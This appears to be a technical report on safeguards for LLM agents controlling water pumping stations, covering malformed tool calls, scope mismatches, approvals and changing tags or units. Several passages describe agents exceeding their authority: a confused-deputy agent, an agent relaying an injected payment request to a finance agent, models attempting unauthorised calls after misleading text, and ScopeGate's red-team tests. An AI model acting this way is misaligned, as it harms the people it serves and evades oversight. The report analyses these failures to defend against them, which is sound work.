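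new probability of token *v* = *p*(*v*) ÷ *Z* if the schema allows *v*, and 0 otherwise

Here *p*(*v*) is the model's original probability and *Z* is the sum of *p* over all allowed tokens. The output then always has the right form if the model finishes it.

The value can still be wrong. Suppose the field `run` must be true or false without quotation marks, but the model is about to write "false" as text. In this invented example, it gives 90% probability to a quotation mark, 6% to `true` and 4% to `false`. Blocking the quotation mark leaves *Z* = 0.10, so `true` now has 60% and `false` 40%. The model can then produce a valid command to start the pump, even though it was about to write "false".

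Two studies of small models measured the effect of constrained decoding and seem to disagree. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four models produced output with the right form in 78.6% to 92.9% of tasks. All five reached 100% with constraints, and the content usually improved too. For example, two models had written a price as the text "4.98", and the constraint made them write the number 4.98 instead. But the smallest model left out one of two required calls, and the constraint did not fix this because the schema allowed a list with one call.

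In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The share of correct entries was 91.5% without constrained decoding and 48.0% with it, although every entry had a valid form in both cases. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

The results probably differ because many of Chavan's models made format errors that the constraint could fix, while Ray's model already got the format right, so the constraint could only reduce its accuracy. Ray recommends letting the model work out the answer freely before a second step puts it into the required format. A utility that runs a small model on site should measure how many commands are correct with and without the constraint, because counting only valid commands would have missed the problem in Ray's test.

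Strict validation checks the finished message separately and doesn't rely on the model. It confirms that the message has every required field and no unknown ones, and that each value has the right type and is within its allowed range. It can't verify that 85% was the right speed or that P-1 was the right pump.

The agent may not notice a wrong value afterwards either. Gurram replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Agents rarely recovered by noticing the odd result and repeating the call correctly.

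### How often do models get a tool call wrong?

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models on 750 examples from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of tool calls. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Fully correct | Wrong value | Wrong type | Unreadable syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B | 91.2% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
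| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 80.1% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| gemma-3-1b | 13.7% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% |

The remaining errors include missing fields and invented names. Qwen3-8B almost never wrote unreadable syntax, but it gave a wrong value in about 1 in 18 calls. Strict parsing would catch the errors in the last two columns but miss most of the wrong values.

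These were single, clearly described calls. Models do substantially worse on the same leaderboard when a task takes several turns, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures.

Yeats and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect wrong calls from a model's internal state. When the classifiers were set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, those for the 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of the correct calls. If 100 calls in 1,000 were wrong, an operator would get about 300 false alarms and 90 real ones. That is too many false alarms for a control room, though the classifiers could help engineers choose which logged calls to examine.

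Evidence on larger commercial models is harder to compare. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which uses unfamiliar tools, GPT-5 left out required fields 8.7 times per task at one of the middle difficulty levels. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested agents on real MCP servers, and malformed calls made up 11.8% of the failures for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.6% for GPT-5.5 and 9.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. None of these figures is a rate per call, so a utility can't use them to predict how many commands will be malformed.

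Errors in the form of commands were a minor problem at the one real plant with published live runs. Joo and Kim's checker refused 25 commands, none of which was malformed. The software rejected two more before they reached the checker because they named a setpoint that the plant doesn't open for writing.

Some faults are in the tools, so a better model would not remove them. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 14 reported issues in which a tool's declared schema didn't match the input it received. Another seven involved argument parsing, some because an interface had changed.

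### Requirements that an operator can test

A utility can test its own software by sending it bad messages while it is connected to a spare PLC or a simulator instead of the real PLC. The tester should look for writes at the spare PLC or simulator, because the checker's log may record a refusal even though another program has already sent the command.

| Requirement | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
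| Strict parsing | Send "4,5" as a number, "false" in quotation marks, and a request with two action fields | The checker refuses all three |
| No silent repair | Send a speed command without its closing brace | The checker refuses it and does not add the brace |
| No defaults on writes | Send a command to close V-1 with the closing time missing, then with its field name misspelled | The checker refuses both |
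| Explicit error states | Let the alarm database login expire | The tool returns "failed", never an empty list |
| No duplicate execution | Block the reply to an accepted command so that the program sends it again | The PLC receives one write, and the checker returns the stored result |
| Fail closed | Stop the validation program while a command is waiting | The PLC receives no write, and the operator gets an alarm |

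The agent may correct a refused message and resubmit it, but the correction is a new command. In Yang and colleagues' system, the component that makes changes analyses a failed command and generates a corrected one. At a pumping station, the corrected command needs a new identifier, a full set of checks and its own approval, because it may differ from the one the operator saw.

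## How do scope mismatches put an agent in reach of the wrong equipment?

A strict parser and a command checker can both accept a command for the wrong pump. The command "P-1, 90% speed" is well formed and may be within limits at every station that has a pump called P-1. Whether it reaches the right pump depends on scope, meaning the equipment, actions, data and time period that a task, credential or approval covers.

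Four scopes should match: what the task concerns, what the agent can see, what its credentials (logins and certificates) let it change, and what the reviewer approved. A scope mismatch is any difference between two of them.

| Scopes that differ | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Task and view | The agent must explain a falling tank level but can't read the flow meter at the tank | It blames P-1 for a burst main |
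| Task and credentials | The task concerns P-1, but the login can also move V-1 | A mistaken command closes the valve and bursts the main |
| View and credentials | The agent can start P-1 but can't read the level in its supply well | P-1 starts on an empty well, and only the float switch protects it |
| Task and approval | The task is to slow P-1, but the operator approves "maintenance on P-1" | The agent stops the pump when the tank is low |
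| Credentials and approval | The operator approves one change to 90%, but the login allows any speed at any time | A later command sets 80% without review |

Overly broad credentials are easy to overlook because they cause no trouble until a command goes to the wrong equipment. When credentials cover too little, the system mostly just refuses commands, as it did with the 15 for a disallowed setpoint at the air-handling plant.

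### Two stations, each with a pump P-1

Suppose the utility has two pumping stations, Hilltop and the Riverside station from the working example. Hilltop came later and follows the same drawings, so it also has a pump P-1, a valve V-1, a level transmitter LT-201 and a tank of the same size. But Hilltop must pump water higher, and the town it serves draws 35 L/s.

| Speed of P-1 | Flow at Riverside | Flow at Hilltop |
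|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 L/s | 40 L/s |
| 95% | 54 L/s | 30 L/s |
| 90% | 47 L/s | 16 L/s |
| 85% | 39 L/s | 0 L/s |

Riverside and Hilltop each have a pump called P-1, and both pumps are running at full speed. The agent finds rising vibration on the Riverside pump and proposes reducing its speed to 95%. The diagnosis names Riverside, but the command contains only the tag `P-1.speed`. The checker's tag list has two entries with this name, and the checker uses the one it loaded last, which belongs to Hilltop. The operator, who has just read the Riverside diagnosis, sees "Set P-1 speed to 95%" and approves it.

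Every check passes. The value is between 80% and 100%, the step is 5 points, and nobody has changed the setpoint recently. The plant-state check looks up LT-201 and V-1 in the same list, so it reads Hilltop's tank, at 70%, and Hilltop's open valve. After the write, the checker reads back 95% from Hilltop's PLC and detects that the flow has fallen. The only clue is the size of the drop, which is from 40 to 30 L/s instead of the 60 to 54 L/s expected at Riverside, so a checker that tests only whether the flow fell reports success.

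Riverside's failing bearing runs at full speed throughout, so the vibration there doesn't change, and 15 minutes later the agent proposes 90%. Hilltop's tank now loses 19 L/s, or about 23 percentage points an hour. If the agent then asks for 85%, the hourly limit delays the command until an hour after the first change, when the tank is at about 51%. At 85%, Hilltop's pump can't lift any water to the tank, which would be empty about an hour and a quarter later.

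The remedy is to give each machine a name that is unique across the utility, such as `RIVERSIDE.P-1.speed`. Du and colleagues recommend the same for an agent's tools, because the model usually receives them all in one flat list. They use `aps2idd.acquire_image`, which includes the instrument's name, instead of `acquire_image`. The checker should also refuse any name that matches two entries. Even a unique name can lead to the wrong PLC if someone enters the wrong network address, so each PLC should hold a station number that the checker reads before every write.

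### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that acts on behalf of a requester with narrow ones. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of user and resource, the condition is:

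(employee, database) ∉ *R*, but (agent, database) ∈ *R*

The agent should have used the employee's rights instead of its own.

Common software for building agents can allow scope mismatches. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call and its values are authorised. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a well-formed call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

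Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on a list that the model can't influence. It also refused 48 prepared attacks and 29 attempts by an attacking LLM that received the reason for each refusal. The prepared attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. Testing whether NaN is greater than a limit always returns false, so a rule that refuses speeds above 100% would let it through. A pump's checker should require a finite number between the minimum and maximum allowed speeds. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the checker and the prepared attacks, so an outsider might still find a way past it.

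The same work summarises a test of 27 models with misleading text that presented a harmful action as part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in about 60% of trials on average, compared with about 19% for the 15 flagship models. A utility that chooses a cheaper model probably depends more on its checker.

At a water utility, an agent with a shared service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, could easily be the confused deputy. Suppose operators, planners and trainees all use the same agent, which submits proposals as `agent-svc`, with rights at both stations. A trainee who may view Riverside but not operate it asks the agent to slow P-1. `agent-svc` has the right to propose this, and the operator who reviews the proposal may assume that a qualified colleague asked for it. The log shows only `agent-svc`. The checker should get the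 requester's identity from the login system, never from the agent's text, and accept only proposals that both the requester and the agent have the right to make.

A vendor gateway, through which a supplier reaches the equipment it maintains, can have the same fault. Suppose the pump manufacturer has a contract to monitor bearings, but its gateway can write to every PLC at both stations. The manufacturer's agent requests a test at low speed, and the gateway carries it out without going through the utility's checker. The gateway verifies that the request came from the manufacturer, but not that the contract covers speed changes. The utility should give the gateway a read-only account and route any change through the checker, where it would need the same approval as a proposal from the utility's own agent.

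### Agents that delegate to other agents

When one agent hands work to another, the limits on the original task can get lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the finance agent but not the email that started the request. The same chain leads to P-1 if the messages are maintenance notes and the second agent schedules pumps.

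The second agent is likely to comply because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends them a prompt. In some systems, an agent can also start a new agent that has permissions the original agent lacks.

Two proposals address scope mismatches by restricting how agents delegate authority. *DelegateGuard* (2026) lets an agent pass on a permission only in the same or a narrower form, and withdrawing that permission also withdraws any permissions derived from it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires a cryptographic record that traces each agent's authority back to a person. Under both rules, a diagnostic agent with read access to Riverside could ask the scheduling agent for a forecast but could not ask it to start a pump.

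*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Models* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a PLC-based production system in which a manager agent divides each task among operator agents, one per module. Each operator agent subscribes only to the events relevant to it, and its prompt lists the functions it may call, such as running a conveyor forward for 13 seconds. The agent might not follow that list, so the software that executes the call must also check which agent is calling and whether the conveyor belongs to that agent's module.

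### Permissions and approvals that outlast their purpose

Scopes that once matched can stop matching when a temporary permission outlasts its task. Suppose an engineer gave the agent write access to Hilltop in March for two days of pump tests, and nobody withdrew it. The misdirected speed command could reach Hilltop months later only because that access remained.

A separate credential for each task would have prevented this. For the bearing problem, the login system would issue a credential that only lets the agent propose speeds for Riverside's P-1 and expires at the end of the shift. The checker would compare each command's final destination with the credential and refuse any command addressed to Hilltop, even if its tag was ambiguous. If the PLC uses plain Modbus, the checker has to enforce the credential's limits itself.

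Withdrawing a permission should also stop work in progress. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a check at the start of a task misses a permission withdrawn halfway through. It also warns of orphaned agents, which keep running after the agent that started them is shut down. The checker should therefore look up the permission for every command, and an agent's credential should lapse unless its supervisor keeps renewing it. Du and colleagues want similar rules for locks that reserve an instrument for one user. A lock should record its owner and scope, expire if the owner's program fails, and let an operator revoke it.

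An approval can become unsafe within minutes. Suppose that at 14:00 an operator approves stopping Riverside's pump P-1 because a standby pump, P-2, is running. P-2 fails at 14:02, and the stop command, delayed in a queue, reaches the checker at 14:03. The command is for the right pump and arrives within a five-minute limit, but it would leave the town with no pump running. The checker can catch this only if its rules or the approval require P-2 to be running.

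*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem in business software, where a company approves an invoice for payment and then blocks the supplier. The paper's program, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and a single use. It marks the approval as used before execution starts, so a crash can't make it valid again.

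### A cloud system that separates reading from writing

AOI (Autonomous Operations Intelligence), a system for cloud software that Yang and colleagues described in March 2026, is a useful model for separating what an agent can see from what it can change.

| Component | Task | Access to the cloud system |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Plans and chooses the next step | None |
| Probe | Runs diagnostic commands | Read |
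| Executor | Makes repairs | Write, within 47 command patterns |
| Compressor | Shortens results for the Observer | None |

In one test, the researchers deleted a storage definition, and several programs began to crash. The Observer had the Probe list the failing programs and inspect their storage requests, which revealed the missing definition. The Observer called on the Executor only after this diagnosis, telling it to recreate the definition, delete the stuck requests and restart the programs. The Probe confirmed that all 12 programs were running. The repair took 19 minutes.

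On 86 such tasks, AOI solved 66.3% at least once in five attempts, compared with 41.9% for an earlier system that used the same model. Its average success rate per attempt was 38.6%, compared with 22.1% for the earlier system. Yang and colleagues credit the gain to separating reading from writing, but AOI also stores and compresses information differently, and they didn't test AOI without the separation. These figures measure solved tasks, not how many harmful writes the design prevented.

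AOI also has no human review. An LLM decides when the evidence justifies a repair, and a list of patterns limits which commands it can run. The patterns restrict the kind of command, so a command that restarts the wrong program can still match. This matters because AOI named the faulty component in only 27.9% of attempts. Further training made it investigate more, but its success at naming the faulty component fell from 22.7% to 18.2% on new kinds of fault. In one case, the trained version identified a product catalogue as faulty when the catalogue was being affected by a fault in the advertising service. An agent in a water system would make the same mistake if it attributed the effects of a burst main to a fault in P-1.

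AOI can delete a stuck request and restart a program in cloud software with little risk, but operating a pump is riskier. An agent at a pumping station also doesn't get five independent attempts at the same fault, so 38.6% is the more relevant figure. The Probe reads states that software reports about itself, whereas a station depends on physical sensors, and a level sensor can freeze. A utility can still copy AOI in keeping the planner disconnected from the plant and giving the reader a login that can't write. It also has to add human review and a check that each command names the diagnosed equipment.

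There is little evidence that other systems for running online services can safely be given write access. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 systems that use LLMs. Fourteen only advise, six investigate with read-only access, and two can make changes. Neither of those two has been tested in a controlled comparison during live operation.

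### Tying an approval to one command

*Loop Engineering* (2026), which concerns coding agents, treats an approval as a receipt that works once. The receipt is valid only if all of these conditions hold:

valid = trusted approver ∧ same target ∧ same version ∧ action within scope ∧ not yet used ∧ not out of date

A new version of the code invalidates the receipt, even if the request looks unchanged. Permission to act on a test system doesn't extend to the live one.

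A pumping station can't require an exact match for everything, because the tank level changes all the time. An approval that held only at 70.0% would fail almost at once. The utility should require exact matches for things that change in steps, such as the operating mode, and ranges for measurements that drift. An approval for Riverside's P-1 might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Approver | The operator's personal login |
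| Asset | `RIVERSIDE.P-1`, station number 1 |
| Command | Change speed from 95% to 90% |
| Exact conditions | Normal supply mode, V-1 open, P-2 available, PLC program version 12 |
| Range | Tank between 67% and 73% |
| Time limit | 5 minutes |
| Uses | 1 |

With the pump at 95% speed, a tank that is 70% full gains about 2.4 percentage points in five minutes, so the range allows for normal filling. A reading outside it means the plant isn't behaving as the operator expected.

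The checker has to verify the approval itself. Du and colleagues describe a tool server, BAIT MCP, that operates a device as soon as another program requests it and leaves human confirmation to that program. They say that a program without a confirmation step will operate hardware without review, and that an agent's memory of an approval must not replace the authorisation record. If the agent writes "the operator agreed to this yesterday", the checker should ignore that statement.

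The last comparison should come immediately before the write. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a system that makes a similar comparison for radio networks and rejects the command if it can't read the current version. In an emulated network, the comparison and the command happen in a single step, so nothing can change between them. In some test runs, however, the system checked the age of its data before a waiting period but not after it, so it could act on data older than its limit.

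Plain Modbus has no command that writes a value only if a condition still holds. The checker can instead place the command and its conditions in spare registers. The PLC's program then compares the conditions with its own readings and, if they hold, applies the command in the same cycle.

A final comparison can show whether anything else changed. EffectMatch holds a database update in a temporary state, lists every change it would make, and cancels it if the list differs from what someone approved. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct update and stopped every incorrect one. A utility can't hold a pump in a temporary state, but it can compare all setpoints at both stations before and after each command. After the first misdirected command, the comparison would have shown that Hilltop's P-1 setpoint had changed and Riverside's had not. The comparison should use SCADA records,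 because the checker's tag list was the source of the mistake.

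## What happens when tags, units or interfaces change under the agent?

A tag list with a unique name for every machine is correct only until someone replaces a sensor or updates a controller. The list is part of a schema that the plant and the agent's software share, which covers names, types, units, scales and order. If only one system changes, the other may raise an error or continue with a wrong value that looks normal. An error stops the agent's work until someone fixes it, but the agent can issue a command based on a wrong value.

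Most changes can have either effect, depending on the details:

| Change | Raises an error if | Leaves a plausible value if |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or reused tag | The old name no longer exists | The name LT-201 now belongs to the level in the supply well |
| Shifted registers | The controller has no register at the old address | Another setpoint now occupies that address |
| New unit or scale | The number falls outside the permitted range | 90 cm looks like 90% |
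| Altered status codes | The new code isn't on the agent's list | Code 1 used to mean "running" and now means "ready" |
| Lost quality flags | The program requires a flag | The program treats a missing flag as "good" |
| New tool definition | The tool has a new required argument | The new argument is optional and changes something |
| Replaced firmware | The connection fails | The new version has rearranged registers or codes |

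Altered status codes are easy to miss because an agent often receives them as words. In the production system that Xia and colleagues built, a program called a data observer uses fixed rules to turn changes in PLC data into sentences. The same bit changing from 0 to 1 can mean "motor on" for the machine and "logistics task starts" for production planning. If a PLC update at a pumping station changes what a code means and nobody updates the rules that translate it, the agent may read that pump P-1 is running when it is off.

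### A level transmitter that switches from percent to centimetres

Suppose LT-201 at Riverside fails, and technicians switch off P-1 while they fit a new transmitter that reports the depth in centimetres. They change the PLC's start and stop levels from 40% and 90% to 160 cm and 360 cm, so automatic control still works. But nobody changes the unit in the tag list that the agent and the command checker share.

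| Time | P-1 | True depth | Agent's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Off | 90 cm | 90% |
| 10:10 | Technicians start it | 66 cm | 66% |
| 10:20 | On | 90 cm | 90% |

At 10:20, the tank is 22.5% full, but the agent reads it as 90%, a level at which the PLC should have stopped the pump. Because the pump is still running, the agent concludes that the automatic stop has failed and that the tank will overflow in about 17 minutes, so it proposes stopping P-1 by hand. This would be sensible if the reading were right, but at the true level the tank would be empty about 37 minutes after the pump stopped.

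The reading passes a range check of 0 to 100. That check would catch the fault at any depth above 1 m, which covers three quarters of the tank, but it misses the fault when the tank is nearly empty and stopping the pump does the most harm. The checker's own test of the tank level also passes, because it uses the same tag list.

Joo and Kim found that names and units normally help an agent a great deal. But an agent that depends this much on labels will probably trust a wrong one, whereas a missing unit might make it ask for clarification.

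### Checking the level against the flow meters

A mass balance can reveal the fault. The water that enters a tank, minus the water that leaves it, must equal the change in the stored volume, so the level readings imply a net flow:

net flow = change in depth × floor area ÷ time

Between 10:00 and 10:10, P-1 was off and the outflow meter showed 30 L/s. The LT-201 reading fell by 24. If this means 24 cm, the tank lost 0.24 m × 75 m² = 18 m³ in 600 seconds, or 30 L/s, which matches the meter. If it means 24% of the 4 m depth, the tank lost 0.96 m × 75 m² = 72 m³, or 120 L/s, which is four times the metered flow. The factor of four also suggests that centimetres were confused with percent, because 1% of this tank's depth is 4 cm.

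Ordinary measurement errors are much smaller than this. If LT-201 reports whole numbers, an error of one unit changes the implied flow by 5 L/s over ten minutes. The same error changes the implied flow by 50 L/s over one minute, so the check needs several minutes of data.

Smaller changes of scale are harder to find and can still be serious. Suppose the technicians instead fit a 4 to 20 milliamp transmitter with a range of 5 m, and the PLC still assumes 4 m. A full tank then reads 80%, so the PLC never stops the pump at 90% and the tank overflows. A net flow of 30 L/s looks like 24 L/s when calculated from the level readings. While P-1 is running, a 5% error in each flow meter could put the metered net flow between 25.5 and 34.5 L/s, so 24 L/s is only just outside the range. With P-1 off, only the outflow meter matters and the range narrows to 28.5 to 31.5 L/s, which makes the error easier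 to detect. The checker should therefore run the balance with the pump off as well as on.

A mass balance can't detect a scale error while the level is steady, for example when P-1 runs at 80% speed and inflow matches demand. It also misses a constant offset, because a transmitter that always reads 50 cm too high still shows the right changes. A separate level switch or a manual measurement would reveal the offset.

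Joo and Kim's plant description contains two consistency checks based on physical relations. None of their tasks needed the checks, so it is unknown whether they help an agent. At a pumping station, the checker should do the calculations for these checks.

The best-known failures from mismatched units happened outside the water industry. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another expected newton-seconds, making the values wrong by a factor of about 4.45. The team had noticed conflicts in the data but discussed them by email instead of using the formal reporting procedure. In 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel in flight because staff had used the conversion factor for pounds when the aircraft needed kilograms. They rechecked the fuel at a stopover but missed the error because they used the same wrong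 factor. A range check or simulation that relies on the faulty tag list can miss an error for the same reason.

### Modbus addresses and word order

*MODBUS APPLICATION PROTOCOL SPECIFICATION V1.1b* (Modbus-IDA, 2006) numbers data items from 1 but addresses them in messages from 0, so item X has address X − 1. Some client programs take the item number and subtract 1, while others take the address. Replacing one kind of program with the other can make a utility's system read or write the register next to the intended one.

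Suppose the PLC at Riverside is in its original form, with levels in percent. It keeps P-1's starting level of 40 in register 101, its stopping level of 90 in register 102 and its speed in register 103. After a software update, the checker uses 101 as an address, but address 101 belongs to register 102. An operator approves raising the starting level to 45%, and the checker sets the stopping level to 45% instead. P-1 then runs in short bursts, starting about every 17 minutes, and the tank never gets more than 45% full.

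If the agent is about to write 45 to the wrong register, a checker can catch the mistake by reading that register first, because it finds 90 instead of the expected 40. Reading the value back after the write doesn't reveal the mistake, because the checker reads the same wrong register and finds 45. An address that doesn't exist is less dangerous, since the controller returns an exception code.

The specification also lets each manufacturer decide how register numbers map to a device's memory. A new controller or firmware version can rearrange every register and still follow the protocol.

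A Modbus register has 16 bits, so a 32-bit number needs two registers, and its halves can come in either order. *OPEN MODBUS/TCP SPECIFICATION* (Swales, 1999) puts the more significant half first in its general rule, but the less significant half first in its appendix on Modicon PLCs. Modbus-IDA's example of byte order covers only a single register. The order differs between manufacturers, and the Python library MinimalModbus has a setting for it, according to its documentation, *Modbus details*.

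A replacement flow meter may send the two halves of a 32-bit floating-point number in the opposite order. A flow of 60.0 L/s is stored as 4270 0000 in hexadecimal, but the program would then read 0000 4270, a number so small that it appears as 0.0. A flow of 60.3 L/s also appears as 0.0. With P-1 running and no measured flow to the tank, the agent may report a burst main. The mass balance contradicts this, because the tank is filling. Other numbers become far too large when their halves are swapped, and a range check would catch those.

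### OPC UA addresses that change after a restart

OPC UA addresses can also change. In their agent's prompt, Hofmann and colleagues listed the address of each machine value, such as `ns=4;i=12` for a temperature. The 12 identifies the value within a namespace, a group of names that usually comes from one supplier or model. The 4 is only that namespace's position in a table on the server, so it changes if the namespace moves in the table.

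OPC Foundation's *6.3.1 ServerType*, part of the OPC UA standard, forbids a server from changing or deleting entries in its namespace table while a client has a session open. The positions of entries can change between sessions. The standard recommends against this but accepts that it can't always be avoided, so clients that store positions should check them at the start of each session. A contributor to the forum thread *Change of Namespaces after the server has started* adds that a server with no clients connected can update its namespaces without generating a change event.

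Suppose Riverside's pumps P-1 and P-2 come from the same manufacturer and use the same numbering, with P-1 in namespace 4 and P-2 in namespace 5. After a restart, the two namespaces swap positions. The address `ns=4;i=11`, which used to be P-1's speed, is now P-2's speed. Reads and writes still succeed, so a command to slow the pump with the failing bearing slows the healthy one instead.

Each namespace also has a permanent text identifier, its URI. *Namespaces*, a page in the manual of the PLC maker Beckhoff, advises clients to look up the position from the URI at every connection. The lookup can fail, as a user reported in the support thread *after opcuaserver restart not all namespaces are available*. If the URI is missing, the checker should refuse the command rather than use the old position.

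### Warnings about new units and bad data

Unlike plain Modbus, OPC UA can warn a client that a value's meaning has changed. OPC Foundation's *7.38.1 General* describes a status code that marks each value as good, uncertain or bad, and a client must never use a bad one. The code also has a SemanticsChanged bit, which a server should set when, for example, a new unit could cause errors. An entry in the OPC Foundation's issue tracker describes a temperature reading that changes from 25 °C to 78 °F. The number more than triples although the temperature rises by only 0.6 °C, and the second value should have this bit set.

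An agent can easily miss this warning because the server sets it on only one notification after the change and never includes it in an ordinary read. A historian should pass on the status codes it has stored, according to OPC Foundation's *6.2.3 Semantics changed*, but if it stores only numbers and times, the replica that the agent queries has neither the warning nor the quality flags.

An agent that needs a value only once a minute can avoid the problem by also requesting the unit each time. OPC Foundation's *5.3 Semantic Property handling* recommends this separate read where someone may reconfigure the data. It works only if the server has the right unit. In the LT-201 example, nobody updated the unit, so the server would still report percent and give no warning, whereas the mass balance doesn't depend on anyone declaring the change.

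### Tools that keep their name but gain a new function

The agent's tools can change as well. Suppose a pump supplier's `pump_status` tool returns a pump's state. An update adds an optional argument, `clear_trip`, which resets the pump after a protective shutdown. The supplier sets it to true by default to save operators a step. P-1 then trips because its motor is too hot, and the agent calls `pump_status` to check it. The call clears the trip, and the PLC restarts the hot motor because the tank is below the level at which the pump starts.

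A tool such as `pump_status` can change while its name stays on the list of permitted tools, so the agent's usual call is still allowed. In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), requests sent over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can filter calls without reading the rest of the request. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on this revision, servers reject requests whose header and body disagree. These checks confirm which tool the agent called, but not what the tool now does.

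A "read-only" label doesn't guarantee that a tool is read-only either. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) explained in March that such labels are only hints, and that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. They advise developers to put safety guarantees in deterministic controls. Clients may skip confirmation for a tool labelled read-only on a trusted server, which is a risk if an honest supplier changes the tool but forgets to update the label. A read-only account on the PLC would still have blocked the reset.

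In September 2025, an update to postmark-mcp, a tool that lets agents send email, made it secretly copy every message to an outside address, according to the security company Koi. Earlier versions had worked as expected, so approving the tool once gave users no protection against the change.

Hofmann and colleagues note that a central MCP server can provide the same tools to LLMs in different departments, while each LLM gets its machine data from its own prompt. This is convenient, but one faulty update reaches every agent at once. The addresses in the prompts also have to be updated separately, so a corrected tool may still receive an old address.

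A list of permitted addresses can also allow the wrong action. Suppose the checker allows values from 80 to 100 in register 103, which sets pump P-1's speed. A new PLC program then inserts a register at the start of the block and moves the others up by one, so register 103 now holds the tank level at which P-1 stops. A command for 100% speed now sets that level to 100%. If the level sensor LT-201 reads one percentage point low, P-1 never stops and the tank overflows.

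### Versions and fingerprints

One defence is to make incompatible changes cause errors. Unified Automation's *ANSI C Based OPC UA Client/Server/PubSub SDK* describes the rule for standard OPC UA namespaces. A new version may add types and optional features, but a change that breaks an existing type needs a new URI. A utility can apply the same rule to its tags. When LT-201 switches from percent to centimetres, the tag `RIVERSIDE.LT-201.cm` should replace `RIVERSIDE.LT-201.percent`. An agent that requests the old tag then gets an error instead of a wrong level.

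The checker also needs a way to detect changes that nobody announced. It can calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the data behind it changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The fingerprint for Riverside should cover:

- each tag's name, address, data type, word order, scale, unit and status codes
- the PLC's program and firmware versions
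- the OPC UA namespace URIs
- the full definition of each tool and the version of the software behind it

An engineer reviews these details and stores the approved fingerprint. Later the checker collects the details again, directly from the equipment and servers where possible, and compares them with the fingerprint. Rereading the stored tag list would only compare the list with itself. Modbus function 43 reads a device's identification, though many older devices don't support it. The checker should use this function itself, so the agent's connection can stay limited to ordinary reads.

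Some changes leave the fingerprint untouched, which is why the checker needs physical checks as well:

| Change | Does the fingerprint reveal it? | Does a mass balance reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| New PLC program with shifted registers | Yes, through the program version | Only if it affects level or flow readings |
| Digital transmitter with a new unit | Only if the transmitter or server reports the unit | Yes, once the level changes |
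| Analogue transmitter with a wider range | No | Yes, if the flow meters are accurate enough |
| `pump_status` with a new argument | Yes | No |
| New code behind an unchanged tool definition | Only if the software version also changes | No |

The comparison should take place at the start of every task and again just before each write. MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions, so the protocol no longer marks when one starts (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers instead specify how long a tool list stays fresh. If that period is an hour, a client may be working from an hour-old list. Clients receive notices of changes to the list only if they request them.

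If the fingerprints differ, the checker should suspend proposals for the affected station, cancel pending approvals and show the operator what changed. A failed mass balance should have the same effect. The PLC keeps running the pumps and the agent can keep reading data, but the agent's diagnosis page should carry a warning. Only an engineer should be able to approve the new fingerprint and lift the suspension. Each station needs its own fingerprint, because engineers who get an alarm at Riverside for every edit at Hilltop may start approving changes without looking.

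### Management of change

Many industrial plants already have a procedure called management of change, in which staff review and record a modification before anyone makes it. A utility that uses an agent should add a question to the form: which parts of the agent and its checker depend on this equipment? For the new LT-201, the answer includes more than the tag list:

- the plant description in the agent's prompt, which still gives P-1's levels in percent
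- the checker's limits and the level at which the monitor returns control to the PLC
- the alarm limits and the reviewed text for each alarm
- the simulation that predicts what a command will do
- the historian, where a query that spans the replacement mixes percent and centimetres

Joo and Kim's plant description makes such a list easier to make because it links every calculated quantity to its inputs and assumptions. For example, two assumptions about flow sensors affect six quantities. If a test shows one of these assumptions is wrong, staff can look up which results to recalculate. A small utility could do the same with an extra column in its tag spreadsheet.

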